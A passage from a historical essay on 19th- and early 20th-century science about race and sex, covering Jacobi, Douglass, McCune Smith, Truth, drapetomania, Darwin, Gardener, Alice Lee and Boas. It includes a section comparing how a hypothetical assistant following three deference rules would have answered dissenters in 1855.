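Jacobi and her colleagues followed six women for one to three months. All six were students under considerable mental strain, the sort of women Clarke worried about. Victoria White and Mary Baldwin, two doctors who helped with the urea tests, worked with other women from the New York Infirmary. They collected each woman's urine for 24 hours at a time and measured the urea. They also recorded pulse and temperature, tested hand strength with a spring device called a dynamometer, and had one woman lift weights.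 In further tests, Jacobi traced the pulse at the wrist with an instrument to estimate the pressure in the artery.

In seven of the ten cycles with enough data, the women produced more urea just before menstruation than in the middle of the cycle. Urea fell during menstruation in nine of fourteen cycles and rose in the other five. Temperature rose slightly before menstruation in most cycles and fell during it, usually by a few tenths of a degree Fahrenheit. Physiologists have since confirmed this pattern and traced the rise to the hormone progesterone. Arterial pressure also seemed to rise beforehand and fall after bleeding began.

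The strength results are the most relevant to whether women could work. In fifteen comparisons with the preceding days, strength was lower during menstruation in seven, higher in seven and unchanged in one. Jacobi put most trust in the weight-lifting tests, in which one woman's average fell during each menstruation, but by no more than 4 per cent. Her strength rose as she practised over the three months, from 253 pounds lifted during menstruation in the first month to 288 in the third.

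Six women are too few to establish what is normal, and urea was a poor measure because it depends heavily on how much protein a person eats. But Jacobi had many more observations than Rabuteau, and she printed her daily figures so that other doctors could check them. Her figures make it hard to believe that menstruation regularly left healthy women incapable of work.

Her explanation was weaker than her data. She proposed that women gradually build up a surplus of nourishment each month, in case of pregnancy, and lose it in menstruation if they do not conceive. She thought this surplus came mainly from nourishment that men used for larger muscles. Like Clarke, she assumed that the body divides limited resources among its functions, but she thought menstruation used up a surplus and did not weaken a healthy woman. She also believed that the demands of reproduction made women more liable to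 hysteria. Like Tiedemann, she shared a doubtful premise with her opponents.

Jacobi wrote that "nothing in the nature of menstruation" made rest necessary or even desirable for women whose nutrition was normal. Becker Medical Library's summary overstates this, saying that she found no reason whatsoever for women to rest during menstruation. She thought employers should let women in pain rest whenever possible. She also advised women in general to take frequent short breaks at any time of the month, a much smaller concession than a week away from study.

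### The graduates' survey of 1885

Jacobi had asked about menstrual pain, but Clarke had predicted more broadly that college would ruin women's health. By the 1880s there were enough women graduates to test this prediction. The Association of Collegiate Alumnae, which women graduates had founded a few years earlier, sent a long questionnaire to 1,290 graduates. The Massachusetts Bureau of Statistics of Labor helped analyse the answers, and the results appeared in 1885.

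Of the 705 women who replied, about 78 per cent said they were in good health and 17 per cent in poor health. Their health had been much the same when they entered college. About a fifth said it had got worse during their studies, but slightly more said it had improved. If college had regularly damaged women's health as Clarke feared, many more would likely have reported a decline.

The association wanted to defend women's colleges, and graduates who were proud of their education may have preferred to report good health. Just over half of the recipients answered the questionnaire, and the mailing list omitted students who had fallen ill and left before graduating. The survey was also a weak test of whether study made women sterile, because most of the graduates were still in their twenties and only about 28 per cent had married.

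## What a deferring assistant would have told dissenters in 1855

By 1885, women graduates could answer Clarke with figures about their own health, but a woman turned away by a medical school in 1855 had no such figures. If she had asked an assistant whether the school was right, it would have given very different answers under three simple deference rules.

- The local rule: state as fact what the leading authorities in the user's part of the world teach.
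- The poll rule: report what most credentialed experts believe, and name any credentialed experts who disagree.
- The evidence rule: report the claim, the evidence for it, and what that evidence would leave unsettled even if it were accurate.

Only the local rule is deference in the strict sense, because an assistant following either of the others keeps saying who believes what. The poll rule still uses credentials to decide whose opinion counts. The evidence rule is harder to follow, because the assistant has to judge how good an argument is and may judge badly.

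The replies in the tables are reconstructions. Each sentence draws on something in print by the end of 1855, and the last column lists the sources in the same order. Hindsight still affects the choice of material, since anyone who knows which side was right will find its best arguments more quickly than an assistant in 1855 might have.

### Douglass on common origin and rights

Suppose Frederick Douglass had asked a deferring assistant whether Black and white people share one origin, and whether their rights depend on it. He gave his own answer on 12 July 1854, to nearly three thousand people at Western Reserve College in Hudson, Ohio. Two student societies had invited him to speak in graduation week, and the college's president, trustees and professors had tried to have the invitation withdrawn.

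In the published text of *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, Douglass thought nobody could prove either side without the Bible, so he asked which side had the weight of the argument. He first criticised how ethnologists chose their evidence. They compared uneducated Black people with the most cultivated whites, such as the senators Daniel Webster and Henry Clay, who were exceptional among whites too. Drawings in their books gave the European a noble brow and the African a distorted face and low forehead. Douglass granted that some Black people looked like the drawings, but named eleven contemporaries who did not, including the writer Martin Delany. If the books showed the best type of European, he said, they should also show the best type of African.

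Douglass found the same bias in what Morton wrote about Egypt. Morton described the Egyptians as brown-skinned, with rather thick lips and curly black hair. Douglass remarked that an American who looked like that would easily be recognised as Black. Yet Morton put the Egyptians in the white race, and allowed only that their descendants, the Copts, might have some Greek, Arab and "perhaps even negro blood". Douglass told his audience to notice the word "even". "To be intelligent," he said, "is to have one's negro blood ignored." If writers reclassify every accomplished African people as white, no accomplishment can count in Africans' favour. His argument was a strong reply to Agassiz, who had argued from Africa's supposed lack of civilisation, and it holds whatever the Egyptians looked like.

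Another naturalist, Charles Hamilton Smith, had written that the woolly-haired races had never framed a grammatical language. Douglass refuted this by holding up a printed grammar of Mpongwe, a language spoken around the Gabon River.

Douglass then asked what the ethnologists stood to gain. Lawyers may question a witness's credibility, and he saw no reason to exempt authors. He estimated that 99 in 100 American supporters of separate origins also thought white people were entitled to enslave Africans. He said that scientific writers "write to please, as well as to instruct", sometimes without knowing it. Slavery kept people ignorant, and slaveholders then cited that ignorance as a reason to keep them enslaved. He admitted that people could suspect him of wishful thinking too, but thought his opponents' pride of race and position outweighed it.

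Douglass's figure of 99 in 100 was a guess, and someone with a stake in a claim may still be telling the truth. Bachman defended slavery but argued for a single origin for all humans. A reader could reasonably respond to Douglass's point by checking the ethnologists' evidence more carefully, but not by assuming the opposite of whatever they said.

Some of Douglass's evidence was poor. He wrongly asserted that intellect always comes from the mother. He thought poverty had given the Irish poor the features of plantation slaves, though he conceded that such observations proved "nothing positively, as to the main point". He misquoted the French traveller Denon on how the Egyptians looked. According to the modern editors of his papers, he also left out Denon's suggestion that the African was perhaps the original type, which would have helped his argument.

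Near the end, Douglass asked what would follow if all his reasoning were unsound and the races had separate origins. He answered that this would have no bearing on slavery, because "a diverse origin does not disprove a common nature." All people have the same wants, he argued, and whatever supports human rights for one variety of mankind supports them for every other.

Thomas Jefferson had made a similar argument in 1809, about ability instead of origin. The French bishop Henri Grégoire had sent him a book on the writings of Black authors, and Jefferson replied in *Letter to Henri Gregoire* that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. An edition of Jefferson's papers published in 1853–54 included the letter, so an assistant could have used it.

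| Rule | Reconstructed reply | Sources, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The races began separately, each in its own region. The African brain is the smallest of the five races'. White people would manage the coloured races better if they did not treat them as equals. | Agassiz, 1850; Morton, 1839; Agassiz, 1850 |
| Poll | Most American ethnologists believe in separate origins, but Bachman, Prichard and Humboldt believe in one. Most American writers also rank the races, but Humboldt rejects any ranking, and Tiedemann concluded that African brains are as large as European ones. | Nott and Gliddon, 1854, with Bachman, 1850, Prichard, 1836–47, and Humboldt, 1845; Morton, 1839, with Humboldt, 1845, and Tiedemann, 1836 |
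| Evidence | People of all races have fertile children together, and intermediate peoples blur the boundaries, which favours one origin without proving it. Morton's African average is nine cubic inches below his Caucasian one, but two chiefs of a single people differed by seven and a half. A person's talent is no measure of his rights. | Bachman, 1850, and Humboldt, 1845; Morton, 1839; Jefferson, 1809 |

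An assistant that deferred to local scientific authority would have given different answers in different countries. In London, where Prichard's followers led the Ethnological Society, it would have said that mankind had one origin. In America, it would have told Douglass, as plain fact, that he was wrong to say the same.

The poll rule would have helped him a good deal. A reader who knew only Morton's name would have learned that two eminent men, a German anatomist and an English physician, had examined similar evidence and disagreed with Morton. This was lucky, because Tiedemann and Prichard might never have taken up the question. The poll also covers only the part of Douglass's question about origins, not the part about rights, so it could leave a reader thinking that the rights of Black Americans had to wait until naturalists agreed about hybrids.

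### Smith on insanity and freedom

James McCune Smith wanted to know whether freedom drove Black people insane. The leading authority on this question was the government, whose 1840 census seemed to prove that it did.

| Rule | Reconstructed reply | Sources, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Local | In the states that have freed their slaves, Black people have sunk into vice and pauperism, and one in 96 is deaf, blind, insane or an idiot. Any errors in the census are as likely to fall on one side as the other. | Calhoun, 1844; Weaver, 1845 |
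| Poll | The State Department stands by the census. Edward Jarvis, a specialist in insanity, and the American Statistical Association reject its figures. | Weaver, 1845; Jarvis, 1844, and the association's memorial, 1844 |
| Evidence | The census lists 186 insane Black people in 115 northern towns where it counted no Black residents. It also counts 133 white patients at Worcester as Black. Nobody keeps records of deaths among slaves, so nobody can compare their death rate with that of free people. | Smith, 1844, for all three sentences |

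The poll rule does well here only from late 1842, when Jarvis began to correct himself. The evidence rule could have worked earlier, because the impossible town figures were in the printed census, but no rule guarantees that an assistant would have thought to look for them.

A poll could also have missed Smith. He had a medical degree from Glasgow, but the editors of Douglass's papers record that Columbia, Geneva Medical College and the New York Academy of Medicine all refused him. A list of experts drawn from American colleges and societies would have left out one of the people who had checked the census most carefully. Under the evidence rule, an assistant can use his count of the towns regardless of his credentials, because a reader can repeat the count.

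Smith also answered Calhoun's claim that one in six free Black northerners was a pauper, a prisoner, insane or otherwise disabled. That would have meant about 30,000 people living at public expense. Smith cited the almshouse books of New York and Philadelphia, which listed about one in a hundred Black residents as paupers, the same proportion as among whites. The two cities had 37,000 Black residents, and he argued that poverty was usually worst in large cities. The books omit anyone who got help at home, so the true proportion was probably higher, but one in six is hard to believe.

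James McCune Smith compared death rates among free Black residents of New York before and after slavery ended there in 1827, in a passage quoted by Larry's Library's *James McCune Smith "Vital Statistics"* (2015). About one in 19 died each year in the mid-1820s, and one in 32 in 1840. He called this an improvement of 75 per cent, though on his figures the death rate fell by about 41 per cent. Other changes in the city may have contributed, but the fall counts against the view that emancipation was destroying the people it freed.

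In his memorial, Smith asked Congress for a new examination of the census, a national office to register births, deaths and marriages each year, and a count in 1850 of adults who could not read, with white people, slaves and free Black people listed separately. These records would have let Congress check his claims as well as Calhoun's.

### A woman refused by a medical school

Harriot Hunt applied twice to Harvard's medical school and never attended a lecture. A woman in her position might have asked whether science showed that she was unfit. The poll rule is least useful on this question, because nearly all the credentialed men who wrote about it agreed.

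One of the best replies came from Sojourner Truth, who had no credentials and had been born into slavery in New York State. In *Remarks at the Women's Rights Convention*, delivered in Akron, Ohio, in May 1851, she began by saying that she had ploughed, reaped, husked, chopped and mowed, and asked whether any man could do more. She then asked, if a woman had a pint of intellect and a man a quart, "why can't she have her little pint full?" She said men need not fear that women would take too much, because a woman could not take more than her pint would hold.

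No one claimed to have transcribed Truth's speech precisely (Phillips-Anderson, 2011). The version with the pint comes from a newspaper report by Marius Robinson, a secretary of the convention, about three weeks later. According to Northern Virginia Community College, Truth stayed with Robinson and his wife that year, and he is believed to have gone over the text with Truth. The better-known version, with the refrain "Ain't I a woman?", appeared nearly twelve years after the speech, so an assistant in 1855 could not have quoted it.

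In her argument about the pint, Truth accepted the experts' premise and showed that their conclusion didn't follow. If women really could learn less than men, a medical school that admitted them would lose little, because those who couldn't keep up would fail the examinations, so a ban would matter only to women who could have passed. Truth said she could not read, but she didn't need to dispute anyone's brain weights to make this argument.

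| Rule | Reconstructed reply | Sources, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Women have weaker intellects than men and cannot keep up hard mental work for as long. A woman's reproductive organs act through the nerves on her mind. | Carpenter, 1842; Meigs, 1847 |
| Poll | Medical professors generally hold that women are unfit for the profession. The few who disagree include the teachers at the Female Medical College of Pennsylvania. | Carpenter, 1842, and Meigs, 1847; the college's announcements from 1850 |
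| Evidence | Carpenter reports general impressions and no test of anyone's reasoning. Meigs argues from the lack of great works by women, though he says women are "still in a manner in bonds". Elizabeth Blackwell completed the course at Geneva in 1849, and the dean praised her. Even if women can hold less learning than men, that is no reason to refuse you what you can hold. | Carpenter, 1842; Meigs, 1847; Lee's address, 1849; Truth, 1851 |

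The poll reply is accurate, but it would still have discouraged the applicant. She would have learned that the profession was against her, apart from a few people at a new college who had an obvious interest in admitting women, but not how little evidence the majority had. Blackwell and the first graduates in Philadelphia held degrees, so they belonged in the poll, but a few dozen women could hardly change a count of several thousand doctors. Schools kept the number of women low by refusing applicants like her.

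She needed to know only that nothing in the professors' books showed she could not do the work. The evidence reply does not include the claim that women are as able as men on average, because nobody had good evidence for it in 1855. An assistant that asserted it would have been guessing, though correctly.

### Whether running away is a disease

A reader in New Orleans might have asked whether drapetomania, the disease that Samuel Cartwright thought made slaves run away, was real. Cartwright wrote that the cause of running away was usually "as much a disease of the mind" as any other form of insanity, and more curable.

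| Rule | Reconstructed reply | Sources, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes, in most cases running away is a disease of the mind. It is easier to cure than other kinds of insanity. | Cartwright, 1851, for both sentences |
| Poll | Dr Cartwright, whom the state medical association appointed to report on the subject, calls it a disease. He admits that medical authorities do not know of it, and a medical journal in Buffalo has ridiculed it. | Cartwright, 1851; the same report, with the *Buffalo Medical Journal*, 1855 |
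| Evidence | Dr Cartwright gives no sign of the disease except the running away and sometimes a sulky mood beforehand. He blames masters who are too harsh and masters who are too lenient, so no escape could count against him. Frederick Douglass and James Pennington, who both escaped from Maryland, have published their own reasons for leaving. | Cartwright, 1851, for the first two; Douglass's *Narrative*, 1845, and Pennington's *The Fugitive Blacksmith*, 1849 |

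The local rule again gives opposite answers in different places, since a reader in Buffalo would have learned that the disease was a joke. Local colleagues did little to check Cartwright either. Real Psychiatry (2021), a blog, summarises the historian Christopher Willoughby's finding that physicians usually deferred to Cartwright because of his reputation, even when they disagreed with him. An assistant that repeated the leading man's opinion would have been copying people who were partly deferring to him themselves.

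The poll rule works because drapetomania was far outside medical norms, but a determined believer could have found a respectable precedent. Myers (2014) notes in *Drapetomania* that Benjamin Rush, Cartwright's mentor and the most celebrated American physician of the previous generation, had described a form of insanity he called "anarchia" and blamed it on an excessive passion for liberty after the Revolutionary War. If a poll had counted Rush's opinion as support for the general idea that a love of freedom can be a disease, Cartwright would have looked less isolated.

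In the Buffalo journal's satire, as quoted in the newsletter nopm, the runaway has a sudden convulsion on reaching the northern shore, then seems perfectly well and has no wish to go south again. Its argument is that a mental illness that ends at the border looks very much like a sensible response to the law on the other side.

Only the evidence reply includes what runaways said. Douglass described handing over his wages to his master every week. Pennington became a minister, wrote a history of Black people, and received an honorary doctorate from the University of Heidelberg. Cartwright's theory implies that both men were ill when they ran away. They knew more about why slaves ran away than anyone in the Louisiana medical association. But neither had medical credentials, so an assistant following the poll rule would have no reason to consult them.

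### Rights that do not depend on ability

Douglass, Jefferson and Truth all argued that a claim about a group's nature could be true and still fail to justify how people treated that group. Under slavery, for example, a white farmer who learned slowly was as free as Webster. White people's right to freedom did not depend on their ability, so a lack of ability could not justify denying freedom to Black people. Group averages are even less relevant, because many members of any lower-scoring group will be abler than many members of the higher-scoring one.

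Defending slavery by saying that some peoples, like children, need guardians would at most have justified a very different institution. A guardian has to act for the child's good, and gives up control when the child grows up. But slaveholders sold children away from their parents, and a slave who proved as able as Douglass remained a slave.

The argument is weaker for medicine, because nobody has a right to practise surgery without being able to do it, and a school may fairly refuse applicants who cannot learn. So the woman's case does depend on ability, but only on her own, which the school could test. Truth's reply allows for this, because she asked for the pint to be filled and never claimed that everybody was owed a quart.

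A more serious objection is that separating facts from values may be too easy an escape for an assistant, because false factual claims did harm even among people who accepted that low ability gave no one the right to own another person. Jefferson accepted this principle, and in the 1780s he proposed that Virginia gradually free its slaves and settle them elsewhere. According to the introduction to Jefferson's *Excerpt from Notes on the State of Virginia Query XIV*, his views on racial inequality shaped this plan. He gave other reasons too, including white prejudice and Black people's memory of their injuries, but he also cited "the real distinctions which nature has made" to argue that free Black people should leave.

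Stating the principle also did not make Jefferson more willing to look at evidence. In his letter to Grégoire, he thanked the bishop for his examples of Black intelligence. But the *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow* shows that later the same year he told a friend that Grégoire's credulity had led him to collect every story he could. Jefferson continued to own slaves until he died.

The objection would seem right in one important respect to any reader who imagines the assistant replying, "Free Black people go mad eleven times as often as slaves, but this does not settle whether they should be free."

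A kind reader who believed the figure might oppose emancipation for the sake of the slaves. Calhoun made this sort of argument in his letter to Pakenham, claiming that freedom harmed people's health and morals. An appeal to rights does not answer that argument, so anyone replying to it has to say that the figure is wrong.

Douglass evidently thought the facts mattered. He believed that Black Americans would gain their freedom to the extent that others recognised human brotherhood, and he spent most of a two-hour speech on the facts before arguing that rights did not depend on them. Separating rights from the facts was still useful, because in 1855 nobody could settle some of the factual questions, such as why average skull sizes differed. Tiedemann had based his case for equality on equal brains, which left it vulnerable when critics recalculated his averages. Someone who argued as Douglass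 did could lose that dispute and still have a complete case against slavery.

Smith later combined both kinds of argument in an 1859 essay on Jefferson's *Notes*, excerpted in Theories of Race's *James McCune Smith*. An assistant in 1855 couldn't have used the essay, but much of its evidence came from Prichard and the anatomist Richard Owen, whose work was already in print. Smith began with the political question of whether Black and white people could live together in harmony under American institutions, then turned to the supposed physical differences. He objected that writers had picked out unusual Black skulls, called them the type of the race and compared them with the general type of the whites. He thought this made no more sense than putting the city's grey-eyed white men in a separate race.

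Smith's main example was the facial angle, a measure of how steeply the face slopes from forehead to jaw. One lecturer had given it as 80 degrees in white people, 70 in Black people and 64 in apes, which seemed to put Black people closer to apes than to white people. Smith replied that the apes were young ones, whose faces slope less. Owen had found only 35 degrees in the adult chimpanzee and 30 in the orang-utan. Even if the figure of 70 was correct, Black people were 10 degrees from white people and at least 35 from the adult apes. Smith added that nobody had proved that the facial angle measured the amount of brain, or that intelligence increased with the brain's development. Tiedemann had accepted this last assumption.

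The same essay contains claims as poor as those it attacks. Smith called pure white skin a deformity, and thought he could recognize Virginians and Marylanders by their deep chests, which he attributed to geology. An assistant that deferred to Smith instead of Morton would have repeated these claims as fact.

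## How expert opinion on race and sex changed, 1859–2026

James McCune Smith's essay on Jefferson came out in 1859, the same year as Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Within about fifteen years, Darwin's theory had ended most of the argument over whether the races had separate origins, but experts kept ranking the races by inborn ability until the 1930s or later. An assistant that always repeated the majority view would have taken more than a century to correct its errors, one at a time.

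The dates in the table are estimates of when most experts in Britain and America stopped teaching each claim. Nobody polled the experts, and textbooks often repeat a claim for years after researchers have dropped it.

| Claim | When most experts gave it up | Political change, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The races had separate origins | 1870s in America; never the majority view in Britain | The United States abolished slavery in 1865 |
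| Women are unfit to practise medicine | 1890s to 1910s | Parliament let medical bodies license women in 1876 |
| Higher study ruins women's health | 1890s to 1910s | New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 |
| Women's lighter brains make them less intelligent | 1900s to 1920s | British women over 30 won the vote in 1918, American women in 1920 |
| Some races are less intelligent by nature | 1930s to 1950s | Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 |
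| Black patients need a separate standard for healthy lungs | About 2023 | None |

For about seventy years after emancipation, an assistant in Boston would have kept telling users that Black Americans were born less intelligent. Its answers on women would have changed around the time women got the vote, too late to help suffrage campaigners much.

### Darwin and the end of separate creation

Darwin's theory of natural selection gave monogenists the explanation they had lacked for how one human stock could become so varied without a breeder. Individuals vary, and some variations help them survive and reproduce. Over many generations, these advantages can change a population as thoroughly as a breeder can, so two groups with the same ancestors will become different if they live under different conditions. Darwin later gave more weight to mate choice in explaining the differences between human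 races, arguing that people in different places had preferred different looks.

Agassiz had argued that a species found in unconnected places must have arisen separately in each. Darwin tested whether living things could have travelled between such places. He soaked 87 kinds of seed in salt water, and 64 sprouted after 28 days of soaking, long enough for a current to carry them hundreds of miles. He also hung a duck's feet in a tank where freshwater snails were hatching. The snails clung to the feet and survived for twelve hours or more in damp air. These results didn't prove that Agassiz's trout had travelled, but they weakened his case that the trout couldn't have.

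In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin noted that naturalists had counted anywhere from two to sixty-three human species or races, with Morton counting twenty-two. He took this as a sign that the races shade into one another. He predicted that once people accepted evolution, the dispute over whether the races had separate origins would "die a silent and unobserved death". It largely did after Agassiz died in 1873, although a few anthropologists kept an evolutionary version of the separate-origins theory. As late as 1962, Carleton Coon argued that five races had evolved into modern humans separately.

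Darwin believed that all races shared an ancestor, but he did not conclude that they were equal. Although he hated slavery, he expected "civilised" races to replace "savage" ones. He also repeated average skull capacities from the English doctor Joseph Barnard Davis: 92.3 cubic inches for Europeans, 87.5 for Native Americans, 87.1 for Asians and 81.9 for Australians. In *Contributions towards Determining the Weight of the Brain* (1868), Davis had remarked that researchers had done comparatively little to compare brain size across races. The Royal Society heard his paper just over two years after American slavery ended. Davis collected the same kind of evidence as Morton, and the argument from skull size to mental ability had the same gaps.

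Darwin also ranked the sexes, by comparing lists of the most eminent men and women in poetry, painting, music, history, science and philosophy. He concluded that men's average mental power must be higher. Meigs had made the same flawed argument in 1847.

In December 1881, Caroline Kennard of Massachusetts wrote to Darwin because a speaker at a women's meeting had cited his book as scientific authority for women's inferiority. She hoped there had been a mistake. He replied that women were generally superior to men in moral qualities but inferior intellectually, and that they might become men's equals if they earned their living as regularly as men did. Despite Darwin's eminence as a naturalist, Kennard's answer was better reasoned than his letter. She wrote that women already worked hard, and that nobody could judge them fairly until they had men's surroundings and opportunities.

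### Racial ranking after emancipation

Slavery had been one reason to rank the races, but colonial rule, segregation and limits on immigration were others. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, which argued from death rates, lung capacity and other figures that Black Americans were declining because of inherited weakness. Calhoun had used the 1840 census to claim in 1844 that freedom was ruining them. Hoffman's death rates were more reliable than that census, but he treated the effects of poverty and bad housing as effects of race.

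Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer, wrote the most thorough reply to the race scientists of the period. He joined the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1884 and found that many members regarded the inferiority of Black people as settled. In *De l'égalité des races humaines* (1885), he compared the anthropologists' own tables of skull capacity, brain weight, and head and nose shape, and showed that the ranking of the races changed with the feature an anthropologist chose to measure. He also cited the history of Haiti, where former slaves had founded a state, as evidence against the claim that Black people could not govern themselves.

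Firmin would have counted under the poll rule because he belonged to the field's leading society, but he was one of hundreds of members. French anthropologists largely ignored his book, and it wasn't translated into English until 2000. At a society meeting, Clémence Royer, who had translated Darwin into French, asked Firmin whether he owed his intelligence to white ancestors. Douglass had ridiculed the practice of crediting Black people's intelligence to white ancestry in 1854.

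### The missing five ounces

Anthropologists were equally confident in using brain size to argue that women were less intelligent. In Paris, Paul Broca found that women's brains weighed 181 grams less than men's on average, and he attributed part of the difference to weaker intellect. Gould (1980), in *Women's Brains*, judged Broca's numbers sound but his inference unsound. The women in Broca's data were shorter than the men and had died older, and both height and age affect brain weight. When Gould corrected for these factors, the gap fell to 113 grams. He could not fully correct for body size, so even that figure may be too high.

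George Romanes, a physiologist and friend of Darwin, restated the argument in the magazine *The Nineteenth Century* in May 1887. He wrote that because women's brains weighed about five ounces less, we should expect them to be markedly inferior in intellect. He claimed this showed chiefly in their lack of original work. He supported better education for women, but thought heredity would take many centuries to produce "the missing five ounces". The Spectator's *Mr. Romanes on Men's and Women's Power of Will* (1887) also listed the strengths he granted women, including finer senses, readier tact and quicker learning. The Southland Times' *Mental Differences Between men and Women* (1887), from New Zealand, also described the sexes as having different kinds of mind, but called relative brain weight too "coarse" to show how they differed.

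In *Facts And Fictions Of Life*, the American campaigner Helen Gardener reprinted a lecture she gave in Washington in 1888. She named Romanes but mostly answered William Hammond, a neurologist and former surgeon general of the US Army. Hammond claimed that anyone who compared an average man's brain with an average woman's would "perceive at once" many striking differences in size, shape, folds and grey matter. He concluded that women were incapable of sustained thought or first-class original work.

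Gardener sent leading American brain anatomists a list of questions, including whether they could tell a baby boy's brain from a baby girl's. She asked about babies because a difference found only in adults might come from their different education. The anatomists answered that nobody had ever tested this and that nobody could tell the two apart. Through *Popular Science Monthly*, she then offered Hammond twenty adult brains marked only in cipher, so that he could sort them by sex without knowing the answers, but six months later he had not asked for them.

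Hammond could probably have done a little better than chance. If women's brains weigh 100 grams less on average, the gap Gardener quoted, and weights within each sex have a standard deviation of about 120 grams, someone guessing from weight alone would identify about 13 of the 20 brains correctly. That score would still have embarrassed Hammond, who had said the differences were obvious. Edward Spitzka, a New York brain specialist, wrote to Gardener that averages would only let someone guess the sex of a single brain. Given a hundred brains of each sex, he would expect only that the hundred largest and best-developed included fewer women's brains than men's.

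Gardener also objected to the samples. Anatomists had weighed the brains of famous men but never that of a remarkable woman, so hospital patients and tramps represented women. The famous men's brains differed in weight from one another far more than men's brains differed from women's. By her figures, Byron's brain outweighed Dante's by 487 grams. Her own theory, that women's brains were smaller because women had less chance to use them, was as speculative as Hammond's.

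Gardener also asked the anatomists why they had not corrected their profession's public claims. They said they saw no use in doing so, and that the claims were a good enough working theory. An assistant that learned expert opinion from books and magazines would have found Hammond's claims but not his colleagues' doubts.

Gardener left her brain to Cornell University when she died in 1925. TIME's *Science* reported that the anatomist James Papez had used it as his main evidence that women's brains were physically equal to men's. A single brain could show only that one capable woman's brain was not deficient.

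### Alice Lee measures the anatomists

The statistician Alice Lee decided to test an assumption both sides had made, that brain size was related to ability. She estimated living people's cranial capacity from the length, breadth and height of their heads, using formulas derived from skulls (Lee and Pearson, 1901). This let her compare the capacity of people whose abilities were known.

She used the published measurements of 35 anatomists who had attended a meeting in Dublin in 1898, and ranked them by skull capacity. The top 18 averaged 1,601 cubic centimetres and the other 17 averaged 1,468, yet she wrote that only "a bold man" would call the first group cleverer. Julius Kollmann, one of the ablest anthropologists of the day, had the smallest capacity. The gap of 133 cubic centimetres between the two groups was more than three-quarters of the gap she estimated between average British men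 and women, which was about 172. If a gap of 133 made no visible difference to ability among anatomists, one of 172 was poor evidence that women were less able than men.

Lee also divided 30 women students at Bedford College into clever, medium and dull, based on her experience of their work, and found that these groups did not match groups based on head size. The student with the largest head had a greater skull capacity than all but three of the anatomists. She concluded that skull capacity was not markedly correlated with intellectual power within either sex, and was "quite conceivably not correlated with racial ability".

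The anatomists and students were all educated people, so these small samples could easily have missed a weak link between head size and ability in the whole population. Lee reported that both groups had larger heads on average than people measured at British Association meetings, which might reflect such a link or a well-fed childhood. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903), a larger study of Cambridge graduates, reduced the doubt. It found a correlation of 0.086 between intelligence and head length, and 0.045 between intelligence and head breadth, so head length would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the graduates' intelligence.

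Lee's first paper also weakened the old tables of racial averages. French skulls measured in Paris averaged 1,560 cubic centimetres, but others measured by German methods averaged 1,473, and she attributed most of the difference to technique. That difference of 87 was two-thirds of the 130 cubic centimetre gap between French and African men in Broca's registers. Anyone who compared races using averages from different laboratories could therefore mistake a difference in technique for a large racial gap.

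Sir William Turner of Edinburgh, 28th on Lee's list of anatomists, examined her doctoral thesis and attacked its quality and originality. The statistician Francis Galton had to settle the dispute before London University gave her the degree. Alexander Macalister, who came just below Turner on the list, was more generous. In *Referee's report by Alexander Macalister* (1900), he recommended publishing the paper in full and asked only that she get the men's permission to print their names.

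Lee did her research on heads while working for Karl Pearson, a leading eugenicist. The University of St Andrews' *Extracts from Alice Lee's papers* notes that she argued for women's intellectual equality but did not oppose his racial views. Experts could reject brain size as evidence about sex and still accept it as evidence about race.

In *The Mind of Woman* (1908), the American sociologist W. I. Thomas mocked colleagues who had spent their lives weighing brains, likening this to assuming that clocks of the same weight keep equally good time. He gave the weight of the French statesman Gambetta's brain as 1,160 grams, whereas Gardener had given 1,241. The 81-gram difference was almost as large as the gap she quoted between the sexes.

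### Testing minds directly

If head size indicated so little, psychologists had to test what men and women could do. In *The Mental Traits of Sex*, Helen Thompson (1903) gave 25 men and 25 women at the University of Chicago many tests of movement, the senses, memory, association, ingenuity and general information. To test memory, she had them learn series of nonsense syllables, which nobody would have studied before. The women did better on memory and the men on strength and some mechanical puzzles, but the scores overlapped heavily. She attributed most of the differences to how boys and girls grow up. Her sample was too small and too carefully selected to establish that, but she had tested reasoning, which Carpenter had judged in 1842 from general impressions.

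Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, tested the belief that menstruation disabled women. For *Functional Periodicity* (1914), she gave six women and two men daily tests of speed, steadiness and thinking for about three months, and tested another 17 women every third day for a month. She found no regular fall in performance during menstruation. Jacobi had found much the same for strength in the 1870s, but Hollingworth also tested mental work and included men for comparison. With so few subjects, she could have missed a small effect, but not the incapacity that Storer and Tilt had described.

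By then many psychologists accepted that the sexes were about equally intelligent on average. Some explained the shortage of eminent women by another theory that Darwin had helped to popularise: men varied more, and so included more geniuses and more people of very low ability. Hollingworth and Helen Montague measured 1,000 newborn boys and 1,000 newborn girls at Elizabeth Blackwell's New York Infirmary and found that the boys' bodies were no more variable, though this could not settle whether their minds were. Many later studies have found men's scores slightly more variable on some tests, by amounts that differ between countries, but such a small difference could not explain why a field had almost no women when schools had kept them out.

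### Boas and the immigrants' heads

Anthropologists had long treated head shape as a permanent mark of race. Between 1908 and 1910, Franz Boas, a German-born Jewish anthropologist at Columbia, tested this for the US Immigration Commission by measuring nearly 18,000 immigrants and their children in New York. He used the cephalic index, the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length. He compared children born in Europe with children of the same groups born in America to see whether a new environment affected the index.

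Franz Boas found that the cephalic index, head width as a percentage of head length, differed by roughly one or two points between immigrants and their American-born children in some groups. Eastern European Jews had rather round heads and their American-born children had longer ones, while Sicilians had long heads and their American-born children had rounder ones. Boas concluded that even the features anthropologists considered most stable could change within a generation, though he did not know what caused the change.

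Boas published his raw measurements in 1928, and two teams later reanalysed them by computer. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz argued in 2002 that birthplace had a negligible effect on head form compared with ancestry. The next year Clarence Gravlee, Russell Bernard and William Leonard reanalysed more than 13,000 of the records and concluded that Boas was mostly right. The teams disagreed more about which question to ask than about the numbers. The changes were real but small, so they refute the claim that head form never changes but do not show that environment explains most of the difference between groups. Boas's evidence concerned heads and could not by itself establish anything about intelligence.

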